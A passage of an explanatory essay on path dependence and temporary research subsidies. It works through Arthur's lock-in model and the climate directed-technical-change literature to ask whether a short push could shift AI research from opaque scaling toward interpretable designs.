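# Path dependence and temporary intervention in the direction of AI research

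## Path dependence and the choice between ways of building AI

Most advanced AI systems today are very large neural networks, which people train on examples rather than write line by line. Their makers cannot fully explain how these systems reach their answers. Other ways of building AI exist, and some should be easier to inspect, but they attract much less money and far fewer researchers. Could a government or a group of companies change that with a push lasting only a few years?

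The idea comes from climate economics. In some models, a temporary subsidy permanently moves research from dirty to clean technology, because researchers follow whichever technology is already ahead. Few people have applied that result to AI directly, so much of what one can say about AI relies on how closely AI research resembles energy research.

Both cases rest on path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* begins with railway track. The world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, goes back to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson kept it for his early railways because he was used to it, and later lines copied it so that trains could run through, although most engineers would have preferred a broader track. This is an example of increasing returns,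 where each adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to the next adopter, because makers learn to build it better or users benefit from having what others have.

### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this into a model that economists still use. Four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before he published it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page.

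In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) supposed that two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one. Adopters arrive one at a time, when their old equipment gives out. Each picks the technology that has the higher payoff for them at that moment and keeps it. Half of the adopters lean toward A and half toward B. Nobody owns either technology or can wait to see how the competition develops. The random order in which the two kinds of adopter arrive represents the small events that an outside observer could not have known about.

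Puffert adapted a numerical example from the published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). At the start, an adopter who leans toward A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and one who leans toward B gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to what both types of adopter get from it.

| Adoptions so far | Payoff to an adopter who leans toward A | Payoff to an adopter who leans toward B |
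|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 |
| A 40, B 30 | A 14, B 11 | A 12, B 13 |
| A 80, B 60 | A 18, B 14 | A 16, B 16 |
| A 80, B 50 | A 18, B 13 | A 16, B 15 |

While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, people follow their own leanings and the lead moves as a random walk. Once A leads by 21, even the people who lean toward B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on. With an endless supply of adopters, one technology is certain to reach such a lead eventually (after 441 adoptions on average) and take the rest of the market. With these numbers, each has an even chance of winning. A technology that people value more is more likely to win, but not certain to. If the people who lean toward A preferred it by 3 instead of 2, A would win about 60% of the time.

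Lock-in is a state in which leaving the prevailing technology costs more than any single actor will pay, even if another would serve better in the long run. Some writing about AI uses the word more broadly. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways*, for instance, uses it for a feature of the world, usually a bad one, that stays fixed for centuries or longer. The economic sense is the relevant one for research.

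The example also shows how large a subsidy must be, and how long it must last, to change the outcome. Suppose A has a lead of 121. A payment of 1 to each adopter of B changes nobody's choice, because A is now worth 10.1 more than B even to people who lean toward B. A payment of 15 brings everyone over to B, and A's lead shrinks by one with each adoption. If the payment stops after 90 adoptions, A still leads by 31 and the market returns to A. If it stops after 142, B leads by 21 and needs no more help. The second case is tipping, in which a temporary intervention (a subsidy, rule, purchase programme or pause that its sponsor withdraws after a limited time) moves the field to another branch, and the field stays there. Arthur argued in 1983 that small subsidies to the excluded technology fail to bring it back, large ones drive out the dominant technology, and a government that knows which outcome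 it wants does best to tilt the contest at the outset. He added that governments often do not know which outcome they want.

In the model so far, neither technology is better for everybody. Arthur also published a variant in 1989 in which all adopters are alike and B is better for everybody once enough people have adopted it. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 after the same number. Subsidizing adopters just enough to choose B, until they would choose it without the subsidy, would cost 63 units at the outset and about 380 after 90 adoptions of A.

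The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that sensible people would not let this happen. Somebody who foresaw B's promise could acquire the rights to it, sell it below cost for a while and earn the money back later, which amounts to a temporary private subsidy. They also attacked the favourite example of a bad lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The experiments that found the rival Dvorak layout far superior were dubious, and its real advantage may be 2 to 6% at most. Puffert answers that people lack this foresight with new technologies, so a field can settle on one before anybody knows what returns the others would have brought.

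I don't think that dispute is settled, and it applies awkwardly to AI. A handful of very rich companies could pay for a better branch if they believed in one. That they mostly stay with the leading one may mean that nothing better is available, or that they cannot see it. It may also mean that the benefit of a system people can inspect goes largely to the public and not to the company that builds it, in which case no one would carry out the Liebowitz and Margolis remedy.

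### What AI researchers would be choosing between

Researchers behave similarly to Arthur's adopters, who buy equipment. Aghion, Hepburn and colleagues observe in *Path dependence, innovation and the economics of climate change* (2014) that scientists go where the funding is and where other good scientists already work. In AI, they join a research paradigm, which is a shared way of building AI systems, with its methods, tools, hardware and measures of success. The field has changed paradigm before. The Computing Research Association's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as earlier paradigms.

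The current paradigm is based on neural networks. A neural network converts its input, such as text, into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. The weights start out random, and during training a program repeatedly adjusts them to bring the output closer to the right answer. For a language model, the right answer is the next word in an existing text.

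The transformer, which dates from 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. Its computation for each word can draw on the other words in the passage, and these computations run in parallel, which suits modern chips. It also has fewer built-in assumptions than older designs. This was a handicap at first in image recognition, where transformers overtook older networks only when the training data grew well beyond a million pictures.

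Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computation. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reviews the evidence that scaling works. The prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow, a pattern that held over six orders of magnitude. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

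People can inspect every weight in a large neural network and still learn very little from those billions of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow. Opaque scaling means improving AI mainly by making these networks larger, without designing them to be understood. It is the leading branch, meaning that it gives the best performance for a given cost.

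One of three alternatives that come up repeatedly is to build networks that are interpretable by design, so that people can read their structure without reverse-engineering them after training. This can be done by keeping most of the weights at zero, which leaves each part of the network with only a few connections to trace.

A modular system consists of separate parts with defined roles. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends a version that borrows from psychology, in which engineers can check each module independently. But most such systems so far cover narrow tasks and took experts years to build by hand.

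The remaining alternative is a model that reasons in readable text. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the steps they go through before answering. Developers could instead move to latent reasoning, which happens in the model's internal numerical states and produces no text.

### Who has asked the question about AI

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, an early sceptical talk to an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI would probably transform the world but questioned whether that gave anyone leverage over it. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel also changed the world, but it is hard to imagine what someone early in their development could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would have had few clear ways to help. Garfinkel also thought that long-lasting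 lock-in was rare, and that people are bad at judging in advance what they would want to lock in.

In 2019 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, watched the talk with colleagues and then asked what examples of lock-in there might be in AI research. The contributor looked for choices that a fairly small group of farsighted people could have changed and whose effects lasted for decades, and found two candidates.

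One example of path dependence in AI research is the choice of programming language. Almost everybody in machine learning writes Python, though a stricter language such as OCaml would have prevented certain errors. Another is the habit, in deep reinforcement learning, of specifying in advance the reward that a system learns to maximise. Methods that learn the goal from human behaviour or judgement are probably safer, but textbooks and software libraries could make it easier to keep specifying rewards in advance.

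The contributor called both examples weak, because it was hard to see how anyone could have steered the field to OCaml, and because researchers would probably switch to learned rewards if a leading laboratory clearly showed that they worked better. Something close to that happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their output. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists it among the landmarks of 2022, alongside chatbots. A later respondent on the forum brought up the hardware lottery, the idea that the available chips help decide which research ideas succeed, but doubted that this was a permanent lock-in either.

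Others have since described AI in Arthur's terms. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies his account to AI research and lists work on alternative system architectures as one of Europe's options. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how a widely used design such as the transformer comes to shape industry standards, teaching and research priorities.

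The Google DeepMind plan gives the most specific account of why the current paradigm might keep its lead, though the plan's purpose is to justify planning around that paradigm. The paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital. Work on alternatives is riskier and slower to produce returns, and a switch could strand assets that companies have already bought. The plan notes that the rising cost of scaling increases the incentive to look for something cheaper, but it reports no mature or nascent rival that comes close.

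The case for deliberately steering AI research comes mostly from AI safety. The forum question *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?* proposes that developers favour the safer paths that can still compete, and publish selectively so that others follow. Companies had done little of this by 2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) puts only two papers in its category for alternatives that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning.

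### What would have to be true

For a short push to move AI research for good, four things would have to hold.

- The two branches must be substitutes, so that users will switch from one to the other when relative cost or performance changes. Arthur's own counterexample is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

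- Progress must feed on itself within a branch. If learning runs out, Arthur's model lets both technologies survive side by side. If knowledge from the leading branch also improves the lagging one, a lead counts for less. That may be the case for some proposals: Wiblin, summarising a podcast interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports his claim that "Scientist AI", a design that aims to model what is true, could keep almost all the techniques and data behind current systems.

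- The gap must be small enough to close. For AI a natural measure is the compute multiple, which is how many times more computation the lagging branch needs to match the leading one.

- No later event may reset the contest. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of an advance as big as the language model at 25% within three years, on the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted nine years will, at the median, last nine more. It also expects laboratories to leave new paradigms alone while scaling still works. If both guesses are right, a push could succeed and still lose its effect when scaling stalls and every laboratory starts looking for something else.

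## How a temporary subsidy redirects research in the climate model

The adopters in Arthur's model do no research. Economists who study directed technical change add researchers to their models, where profit and policy affect both the amount of research and its direction. They can then study which technology a scientist would gain most from improving and how a tax or subsidy would affect that choice.

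Much of the climate economics before *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) assumed that technology improves at a given rate whatever governments do. To show the effect of that assumption, Acemoglu and colleagues run their own model with scientists spread at random between clean and dirty work, and find that a government has to keep raising its carbon tax for ever to avoid a disaster. If scientists instead go where the profit is, a government can sometimes intervene for a few decades and then stop.

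### Inputs, machines and scientists

Firms in the model make one final good, which stands for everything the economy produces, out of a clean input (Yc) and a dirty input (Yd). In the climate setting these are nonfossil and fossil energy. The amount of the final good is

Y = (Yc^((ε−1)/ε) + Yd^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the price of the clean input falls by 1% relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty inputs that firms use rises by about ε percent. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Energy, for example, is a complement to the labour and machinery it powers. When inputs are complements, firms need both and spend a larger share of their money on whichever is scarce.

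Workers and machines produce each input. Each sector has its own machines, so a better solar panel does not make a coal plant more productive. The share of income that goes to machines is α, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third.

The number of scientists is fixed. At the start of each period every scientist picks the clean or the dirty sector, and then lands on one of its machines at random. With probability η the scientist succeeds, which multiplies the quality of that machine by 1 + γ and earns a patent lasting one period. Averaged over all the machines in sector j, where j is c for clean or d for dirty, quality changes as follows:

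Aj,t = (1 + γ ηj sj) Aj,t−1

Aj,t is the average quality in sector j in period t, and sj is the share of scientists who chose that sector. In the numerical work a period is five years, and γ and η are set so that a sector with all the scientists improves by 10% per period. With half of them it improves by 5%, and with none it does not improve.

The last factor in the equation matters most. Research multiplies the quality a sector has already reached, so the same effort adds more to an advanced technology than to a backward one. This is state dependence, meaning progress on a branch makes further progress on that branch easier or more profitable. In the model, nothing scientists learn about dirty machines helps with clean ones. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that their results survive some sharing of knowledge between the sectors, though the outcome changes in later models with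 more sharing.

Two of the model's assumptions were made for convenience, but both affect its results. The first is that the number of scientists is fixed, so each one who moves to clean research is lost to dirty research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) warn in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* that this assumption matters, because any push for clean technology then slows the dirty sector and the whole economy. Hémous also co-wrote the 2012 paper. The second assumption is that a patent lasts one period, so scientists consider only the next five years of profit.

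### Why research follows the leading branch

A scientist compares the profit to expect from each kind of research. The ratio of the two is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

where p is the price of an input, L is the number of workers who produce it, and A is machine quality in the period before. If the ratio is above 1, scientists choose clean research. To see how the terms work, suppose that both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, that α is 1/3 and ε is 3, and that clean machines are half as good as dirty ones.

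Economists call the first effect, the quality ratio Ac/Ad, the direct productivity effect. Scientists improve existing machines, so a successful improvement to a clean machine produces one half as good as the same improvement to a dirty machine. By itself, this halves the profit from clean research.

Prices have the opposite effect. Because its machines are less productive, the clean input costs more than the dirty one, 1.59 times as much in this example. Raising that ratio to the power 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 here, gives a factor of 2, which cancels the halving from lower productivity. In this model the price effect always offsets the productivity effect, apart from a small correction for what research adds during the period.

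The remaining effect is market size. Firms buy less of the expensive clean input, so fewer people work in the clean sector and a new clean machine has fewer users. At ε = 3, the clean sector employs about 40% as many workers as the dirty one, and clean research earns roughly 40% as much. If ε were 1, the sectors would employ equal numbers. If ε were below 1, the backward sector would employ more people than the advanced one because firms could not do without its output, and research would go to the backward sector.

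Putting the three effects together and including the correction gives the equation that the rest of the paper relies on:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × ((1 + γ ηc sc)/(1 + γ ηd sd))^(−φ−1) × (Ac/Ad)^(−φ), with φ = (1−α)(1−ε)

When ε is greater than 1, −φ is positive, so the more advanced sector has higher profits. In the example, φ is −4/3, so the last factor is one half to the power 4/3, or 0.397. If all scientists are in the dirty sector, the middle factor is (1/1.1)^(1/3), or 0.969, and the product is 0.384. A scientist who moved to clean research would earn 38% of what the others earn.

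So no scientist moves to the clean sector. Five years later dirty machines are 10% better, clean machines have not changed, and the ratio has dropped to 0.339. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the inputs are substitutes and the clean sector starts far enough behind, all research stays in the dirty sector for good. Dirty output then grows without limit, and the environment eventually passes a point from which it cannot recover. This lock-in resembles Arthur's, but it works through what scientists expect to earn.

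### How large a subsidy, and for how long

Suppose the government adds a subsidy q to every unit of profit from clean research, which multiplies the profit ratio by 1 + q. The government pays for the subsidy with a lump-sum tax, which distorts nothing in the model. A subsidy to the cost of clean research, or a tax on the profits of dirty research, would work equally well.

With ε = 3, a subsidy that is sure to move every scientist must satisfy

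1 + q > (ηd/ηc) × (1 + γ ηd)^(−φ−1) × (Ac/Ad)^φ

With clean technology at half the dirty level, the right-hand side is 1.032 × 2.520, or 2.60. The subsidy has to start at about 160% of profits, so the government adds 160 for every 100 in profit that a clean innovator earns from customers.

Once the scientists have moved to clean research, clean machines improve by 10% per period and dirty machines do not improve. The subsidy that keeps the scientists in clean research shrinks as clean machines catch up with dirty ones.

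| Five-year period | Clean quality as a share of dirty quality at the start | Subsidy needed, as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 160% |
| 2 | 55% | 129% |
| 3 | 61% | 102% |
| 4 | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% |
| 6 | 81% | 38% |
| 7 | 89% | 21% |
| 8 | 97% | 7% |
| 9 | 107% | none |

The government can stop the subsidy once Ac/Ad is above (1 + γ ηd)^((φ+1)/φ) × (ηc/ηd)^(1/φ), which here is 1.1^(1/4), or 1.024. Clean technology therefore has to be slightly ahead of dirty technology. If the ratio starts at one half and clean technology grows 10% per period, this takes eight five-year periods, or 40 years.

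If the government ended the subsidy after 35 years, clean technology would be at 97% of the dirty level, and clean research would earn 0.997 times as much as dirty research even with every scientist still working on it. All the scientists would therefore return to dirty research. After another 35 years clean technology would again be at half the dirty level, so the seven periods of subsidy would have had little lasting effect, even though clean technology had nearly caught up.

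The size and duration of the subsidy therefore depend heavily on the starting gap. If clean technology begins at nine tenths of the dirty level, the government needs only a 19% subsidy in the first period and a 5% subsidy in the second. Each period of delay leaves clean technology another 10% behind and adds one more period of subsidy, so the subsidy ends two periods later. A government that waited ten years would have to start at about 235% of profits instead of 160%, and would finish 60 years from now instead of 40.

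The 160% figure is the subsidy that persuades a scientist who expects to be alone in the clean sector. When ε is above (2−α)/(1−α), which is 2.5 here, clean research becomes more profitable within a single period as more scientists do it. Over a certain range of subsidies, research can therefore settle in either the clean or the dirty sector, depending on what each scientist expects the others to do. If the others have already moved to the clean sector, a subsidy of 144% is enough to keep a scientist there.

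Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that the 2012 paper does not specify which threshold applies and that its simulations use different ones for different policies. He treats the looser threshold as a lower bound and thinks the stricter one overstates the intervention a government needs. He proposes a threshold in between, at the point where scientists who could talk to one another would be better off moving together. Using it instead of the lower bound makes no material difference at ε = 3 but raises the initial subsidy by about 25% at ε = 10. The choice matters at high elasticity because, in the equation, the required value of 1 + q differs between the loosest and strictest thresholds by a factor of about 2.6 at ε = 10, compared with about 7% at ε = 3. In the worked example, the subsidy lasts eight periods under either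 threshold.

### Redirecting research is easier than shrinking the dirty sector

In the paper's model, a temporary subsidy can redirect research whenever ε is above 1. But stopping the growth of dirty output without permanent policy requires the inputs to be strong substitutes, with ε at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α = 1/3.

Dirty production can keep growing even after everybody has stopped improving dirty machines. Better clean machines draw workers out of the dirty sector, which lowers its output. But they also make the dirty input relatively scarce, which raises its price and encourages firms to produce more of it. Clean progress also makes the final good more plentiful, and firms use that good to build dirty machines. In the long run, dirty output is proportional to Ac^(α+φ), so as clean technology improves, dirty output grows if α + φ is positive and falls if it is negative.

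At ε = 3 the exponent is −1, and dirty output eventually shrinks by about 9% per period. At ε = 1.2 the exponent is 0.2. Starting from the same gap as before, a subsidy of only about 19% would move every scientist to clean research, but dirty output would still grow by about 1.9% per period. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that in this weak-substitutes case a temporary subsidy cannot prevent the disaster, and governments would have to regulate permanently. Even with strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy works only if the environment starts in good enough condition to last through the transition.

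By analogy, a programme might move AI researchers to interpretable systems while companies kept deploying more and more opaque ones. That would count as success if the goal were to change what researchers study, but not if it were to change what people use.

If the clean and dirty inputs are complements (ε below 1), a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. Research is already more profitable in the less advanced sector, so scientists work on clean technology without a subsidy until it catches up, and then split between the two. If both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, half the scientists work in each sector in the long run, whatever the government did earlier. Since firms cannot do without the dirty input, its output grows with the economy, and only an end to growth prevents the disaster.

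Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a variant in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less. Subsidies still work, but they have to be permanent and they slow long-run growth, because cleaner versions of existing machines add to the old technology instead of replacing it. This variant may be closer to some AI safety work than the main model. Tools for understanding an opaque network after training improve the leading branch, so if the analogy holds, funders would have to keep paying for them.

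In another variant of the model, research can shift to clean technology without any policy. If dirty production uses up a resource such as oil, and extraction gets more expensive as the stock runs down, the dirty market shrinks and scientists eventually leave it, provided clean and dirty inputs are substitutes. This is less certain when private owners control the resource and set its price with future scarcity in mind, because research stays dirty if the price rises more slowly than dirty machines improve.

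### What the switch costs while it lasts

While the subsidy runs, all the scientists work on improving clean technology, which most of the economy does not use. In the worked example, output grows by about 2.9% in the first five years, compared with 7.2% if the scientists had stayed in dirty research. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown as the number of periods the economy needs, after the switch, to reach the output it would have reached in one period with dirty research. When clean technology is at half the level of dirty technology, this takes three periods.

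The cost of delaying the switch rises with the gap between the technologies and with the elasticity of substitution, ε. When the two inputs are close substitutes, the economy relies almost entirely on the better one, so improving the other adds very little until it overtakes it. A high elasticity therefore makes a permanent switch possible but also makes delay more costly.

A carbon tax could redirect research on its own by shrinking the market for dirty machines, but the paper argues against relying on the tax alone. The best policy in the model combines a tax to deal with today's pollution and a research subsidy to steer future research. If ε is 10 and people discount the future at 1.5% a year, the initial tax would have to be 40 times as high without the subsidy as with it.

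Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain why the market undervalues clean research even when a tax covers the full damage from pollution. An inventor who improves a machine profits from it for a limited time, and later inventors build on that work for free. An improved gas plant yields most of its benefit soon, while the dirty market is still large. Most of the benefit of an improved solar panel comes later, through the better panels that build on it, and its inventor is paid for little of that. This is an argument for subsidizing clean research, but Greaker and Heggedal find in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change* that the subsidy is far less crucial when patents last a long time.

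In the 2012 paper, the estimated loss from using the tax alone ranges from 1.02% to 3.15% of consumption. Wiskich attributes the top figure to an apparent programming error and puts it at 1.78%. With his lower-bound threshold, the losses fall to between 0.22% and 1.65%, so these estimates support adding a subsidy less strongly than the original table does.

### The calibration

To give the model realistic magnitudes, Acemoglu and colleagues matched its starting point to world production of fossil and nonfossil energy between 2002 and 2006. They set long-run growth at 2% a year and defined a disaster as warming of 6°C. They assumed two values for the elasticity, 3 and 10, rather than estimating it. They combined each value with two discount rates that economists had used in the debate over climate policy, Nicholas Stern's 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus's 1.5%.

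With ε = 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately, and clean sources supply 90% of inputs after 30 years. With ε = 3 and the low discount rate, research also switches immediately, but clean sources take more than 100 years to reach 90%. With ε = 3 and the high discount rate, research does not switch until around year 50, and the carbon tax keeps rising for over 185 years. This literature calls a policy temporary if it ends at some point, however long it lasts.

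The starting gap between clean and dirty technology accounts for much of the difference. In the data, there was about 0.16 times as much clean energy as dirty energy. If users switch easily between the two (ε = 10), the model's equations imply that clean technology is at about 76% of the dirty level, since users would buy less clean energy if it were further behind. If they switch less easily (ε = 3), the same ratio implies only 40%. Ignoring any help from a carbon tax, the duration rule then gives a subsidy of four periods (20 years) in the first case and ten periods (50 years) in the second.

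The paper also reports how much consumption would fall, in percentage terms, if there were no intervention for a while before the best policy was adopted, compared with acting immediately.

| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
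| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

The paper highlights the 8.5% loss from a ten-year delay, but this is the highest of the four ten-year figures and depends on both the high elasticity and the low discount rate. Raising the discount rate to 1.5% cuts the loss to 0.69%.

Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) reprogrammed the model and objected to the optimistic reading of it in *The environment and directed technical change*, a comment with the same title as the paper it criticises. They found that even at ε = 10, the slow-growth phase lasts forty years and begins with a decade of 0.5% annual growth, against 2% without the policy. They doubt that any government could get voters to accept this. They also see the fixed number of scientists as a structural flaw, because it rules out the obvious way to soften the transition, which is to do more research in total. In the later published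 version, *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne (2014) conclude that research subsidies do not make ambitious climate policy cheap during the transition, which contradicts the original paper's policy message.

They also regard an elasticity of 10 as implausible, and this part of their criticism seems strong. No 1% rise in the relative price of fossil fuels has ever led to a 10% fall in their relative share within five years, and much of the energy system stays in use for more than 50 years. But they also infer from studies of petrol prices that the true elasticity is below 1, which would make clean and dirty energy complements. They acknowledge that if the elasticity were 0.5, scientists would have moved to clean energy without any subsidy, whereas most energy research has historically been on the dirty side.

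Petrol studies also measure how drivers respond with the cars and filling stations they already have, so they probably understate how much users can switch over decades. The later estimates that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous collect fall between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy in general, and above 3 for electricity. These values are high enough for a temporary subsidy to redirect research and, at α = 1/3, for dirty output to fall afterwards. They are also much closer to the calibration in which the switch takes a century than to the one in which it takes thirty years.

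## When a temporary push does not redirect research for good

In the 2012 model, clean researchers learn nothing from dirty machines and can change fields between periods without losing skill. Economists have since relaxed these assumptions and several others. Most of the changes make the subsidy larger or longer. Letting the branches share knowledge has a larger effect, because it can remove the lock-in that a temporary subsidy is supposed to break.

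### Borrowing from the rival

Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, uses two cases to argue that new technologies often don't start from scratch. Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries. The Bell Labs researchers who invented the modern solar cell relied on what earlier semiconductor work had taught them about silicon. Both are examples of cross-branch spillover, where knowledge gained on one branch also improves another.

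His model keeps the market-size effect from 2012, which draws researchers to the leading branch. It adds an effect in the other direction. The further a branch has fallen behind, the more it can take from its rival, so each of its researchers achieves more. In the two-branch version, Φ measures the total strength of this borrowing in both directions, and lock-in occurs when

Φ < r(1−α)(ε−1)

Here ε is still the elasticity of substitution, but α is now the share of production costs spent on fuel and similar inputs, which Donald sets at 0.4. r describes how much extra scientists speed up a branch's progress. At his value of 0.5, a branch needs four times as many scientists to progress twice as fast.

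With his elasticity of 1.86, the right-hand side is 0.26. He finds that lock-in would return if spillovers were only 60.1% as strong as he estimates, which implies a Φ of about 0.43. With these values, equal input costs and no subsidies, the two-branch model gives the speed at which the lagging branch improves relative to the leading one.

| | Lagging branch half as good | Lagging branch a tenth as good |
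|---|---|---|
| It can borrow (Φ = 0.43) | 1.27 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| It cannot borrow (Φ = 0) | 0.70 times as fast | 0.30 times as fast |

A branch that can borrow from its rival therefore never falls too far behind to recover, because it catches up faster the further behind it is. But if a subsidy puts that branch ahead, the rival borrows from it and catches up in the same way. Once the subsidy ends, the ratio between the two gradually returns to the level set by lasting conditions, such as input costs and permanent policies.

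The formula also shows why the 2012 model's results still hold when some knowledge is shared. Scientists in that model do not reduce each other's productivity, so r is in effect 1. With α at one third and ε at 3, borrowing would have to exceed 1.33 to prevent lock-in, about three times what Donald estimates. Donald therefore reaches a different conclusion partly because of spillovers and partly because of a lower elasticity and diminishing returns to research.

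### Slow change instead of a sudden switch

Without lock-in, even a modest policy has some effect if it stays in place. Donald simulates a permanent carbon price of $51 a tonne, combined with a permanent clean research subsidy equivalent to a 30% tax credit, in American transport and electricity generation. The half-life in the table is the time each sector takes to get halfway to its new long-run position.

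| Strength of spillovers | Long-run change in clean quality relative to dirty | Half-life of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transport: no change. Electricity: clean pulls ahead without limit | Never settles |
| As estimated | Transport: 2.5 times as high. Electricity: 2.7 times | 83 and 97 years |
| Doubled | Transport: 1.3 times as high. Electricity: 1.4 times | 18 and 22 years |

Stronger spillovers make the transition faster but smaller, because progress in the favoured branch also advances the other branch, which limits the gap between them. In the row without spillovers, the same policy is strong enough to tip research toward clean technology in electricity but not in transport, where clean technology starts further behind.

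These half-lives fell between drafts of the paper. Donald (2023) gave 121 years for transport and 127 for electricity in a September 2023 draft with the same title. The 83 and 97 years come from the November 2025 draft, and Donald (2026) rounds them to about 90 in slides for a January economics conference.

He simulates permanent policies, but the equation for the transition also describes what happens after a government withdraws a policy. Suppose a temporary subsidy has left clean technology 50% better, relative to dirty, than it would otherwise have been. If that effect has a half-life of 90 years, clean technology would still be about 22% better 90 years later. Climate policymakers might reasonably accept that, even though the effect eventually disappears.

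The effect would probably fade faster in a field that progresses faster. In the formula, the half-life is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of technical progress, which is 2% a year in these simulations. If progress ran at 20% a year and nothing else changed, the two-branch half-life would fall from about 100 years to about 9. This is an extrapolation from energy, and nobody has estimated the formula's other parameters for AI. Still, it suggests that the effect of a temporary push toward interpretable systems could fade within years if researchers working on opaque and interpretable designs borrow heavily from each other.

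### How good is the evidence for spillovers?

Donald uses citations in American patents to measure how much technologies borrow from each other. If a tenth of the citations in clean-transport patents point to dirty-transport patents, he takes clean transport to draw a tenth of its knowledge from dirty transport. Patents for clean and dirty vehicles cite each other a good deal, while clean electricity draws unusually heavily on technology outside the energy sector. Technologies that receive more spillovers produce more patents for a given research budget. This holds when he uses only the variation in research that comes from differences in research costs between states.

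He then starts the model in 2010 and compares its predictions with what happened. Between 2010 and 2021, hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4% to 9.8% of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30.1% to 39% of electricity. The model tracks both increases, although he chose no parameter to match them. Without the spillovers, it predicts that dirty technology would have become more dominant in both sectors.

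That is a good result for the model, but it covers one decade and two sectors, and the conclusion depends on the elasticity. Lock-in returns at an elasticity of 2.43, which is within the range of estimates Dechezleprêtre and Hémous collected. The half-lives also depend on how he counts citations. If he includes only those added by applicants, not by patent examiners, the slowest part of the transition takes about twice as long.

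### From a big push to a permanent nudge

The purpose of the subsidy changes too. With spillovers switched off, the best policy in Donald's model is what economists call a big push. Clean research subsidies start at 347.5% of a baseline in transport and 210.4% in electricity, then decline to the baseline over about a century. The baseline is the subsidy that would correct for the benefits every kind of research brings to people other than the inventor.

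He says the 2012 paper and *Transition to Clean Technology* (2016) both prescribe large temporary subsidies for clean research. In the 2016 paper, Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr fitted a model of competing clean and dirty technologies to data on American firms. Like the 2012 model, it leaves out knowledge spillovers between the two. The century-long decline comes from his own simulation, so it isn't an estimate of how long the subsidies in the 2016 paper last.

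With spillovers included and carbon priced at its full cost, the best subsidies over the first century average only 38.4% of the baseline for clean transport and 66% for clean electricity. Clean researchers will later build on work done in other fields, so society can prepare for clean production without moving everyone into clean research at once. Clean technologies also pass on relatively little knowledge. Without a carbon price, the subsidies start somewhat higher and rise after the first century. In none of these cases does the government subsidize clean technology only until it can compete and then stop.

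Two of his extensions apply to any technology that improves with use or gets harder to improve as it matures. Learning by doing, where production makes a technology better, has the same effect in the model as a higher elasticity. It favours whichever branch has more users, so it strengthens lock-in, but it also widens the lead of a new branch that breaks through. If ideas get harder to find as a branch matures, the effect is similar to that of spillovers, because the lagging branch still has easy improvements left.

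### Moving the researchers

In the 2012 simulations with strong policy, every scientist changes fields within five years. Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, adds a penalty for moving. Scientists who have just entered clean research are less likely to succeed that period, and this reduction grows with the square of the share of scientists who move at the same time. If the reduction is 25% when everyone moves at once, it is about 6% when half do.

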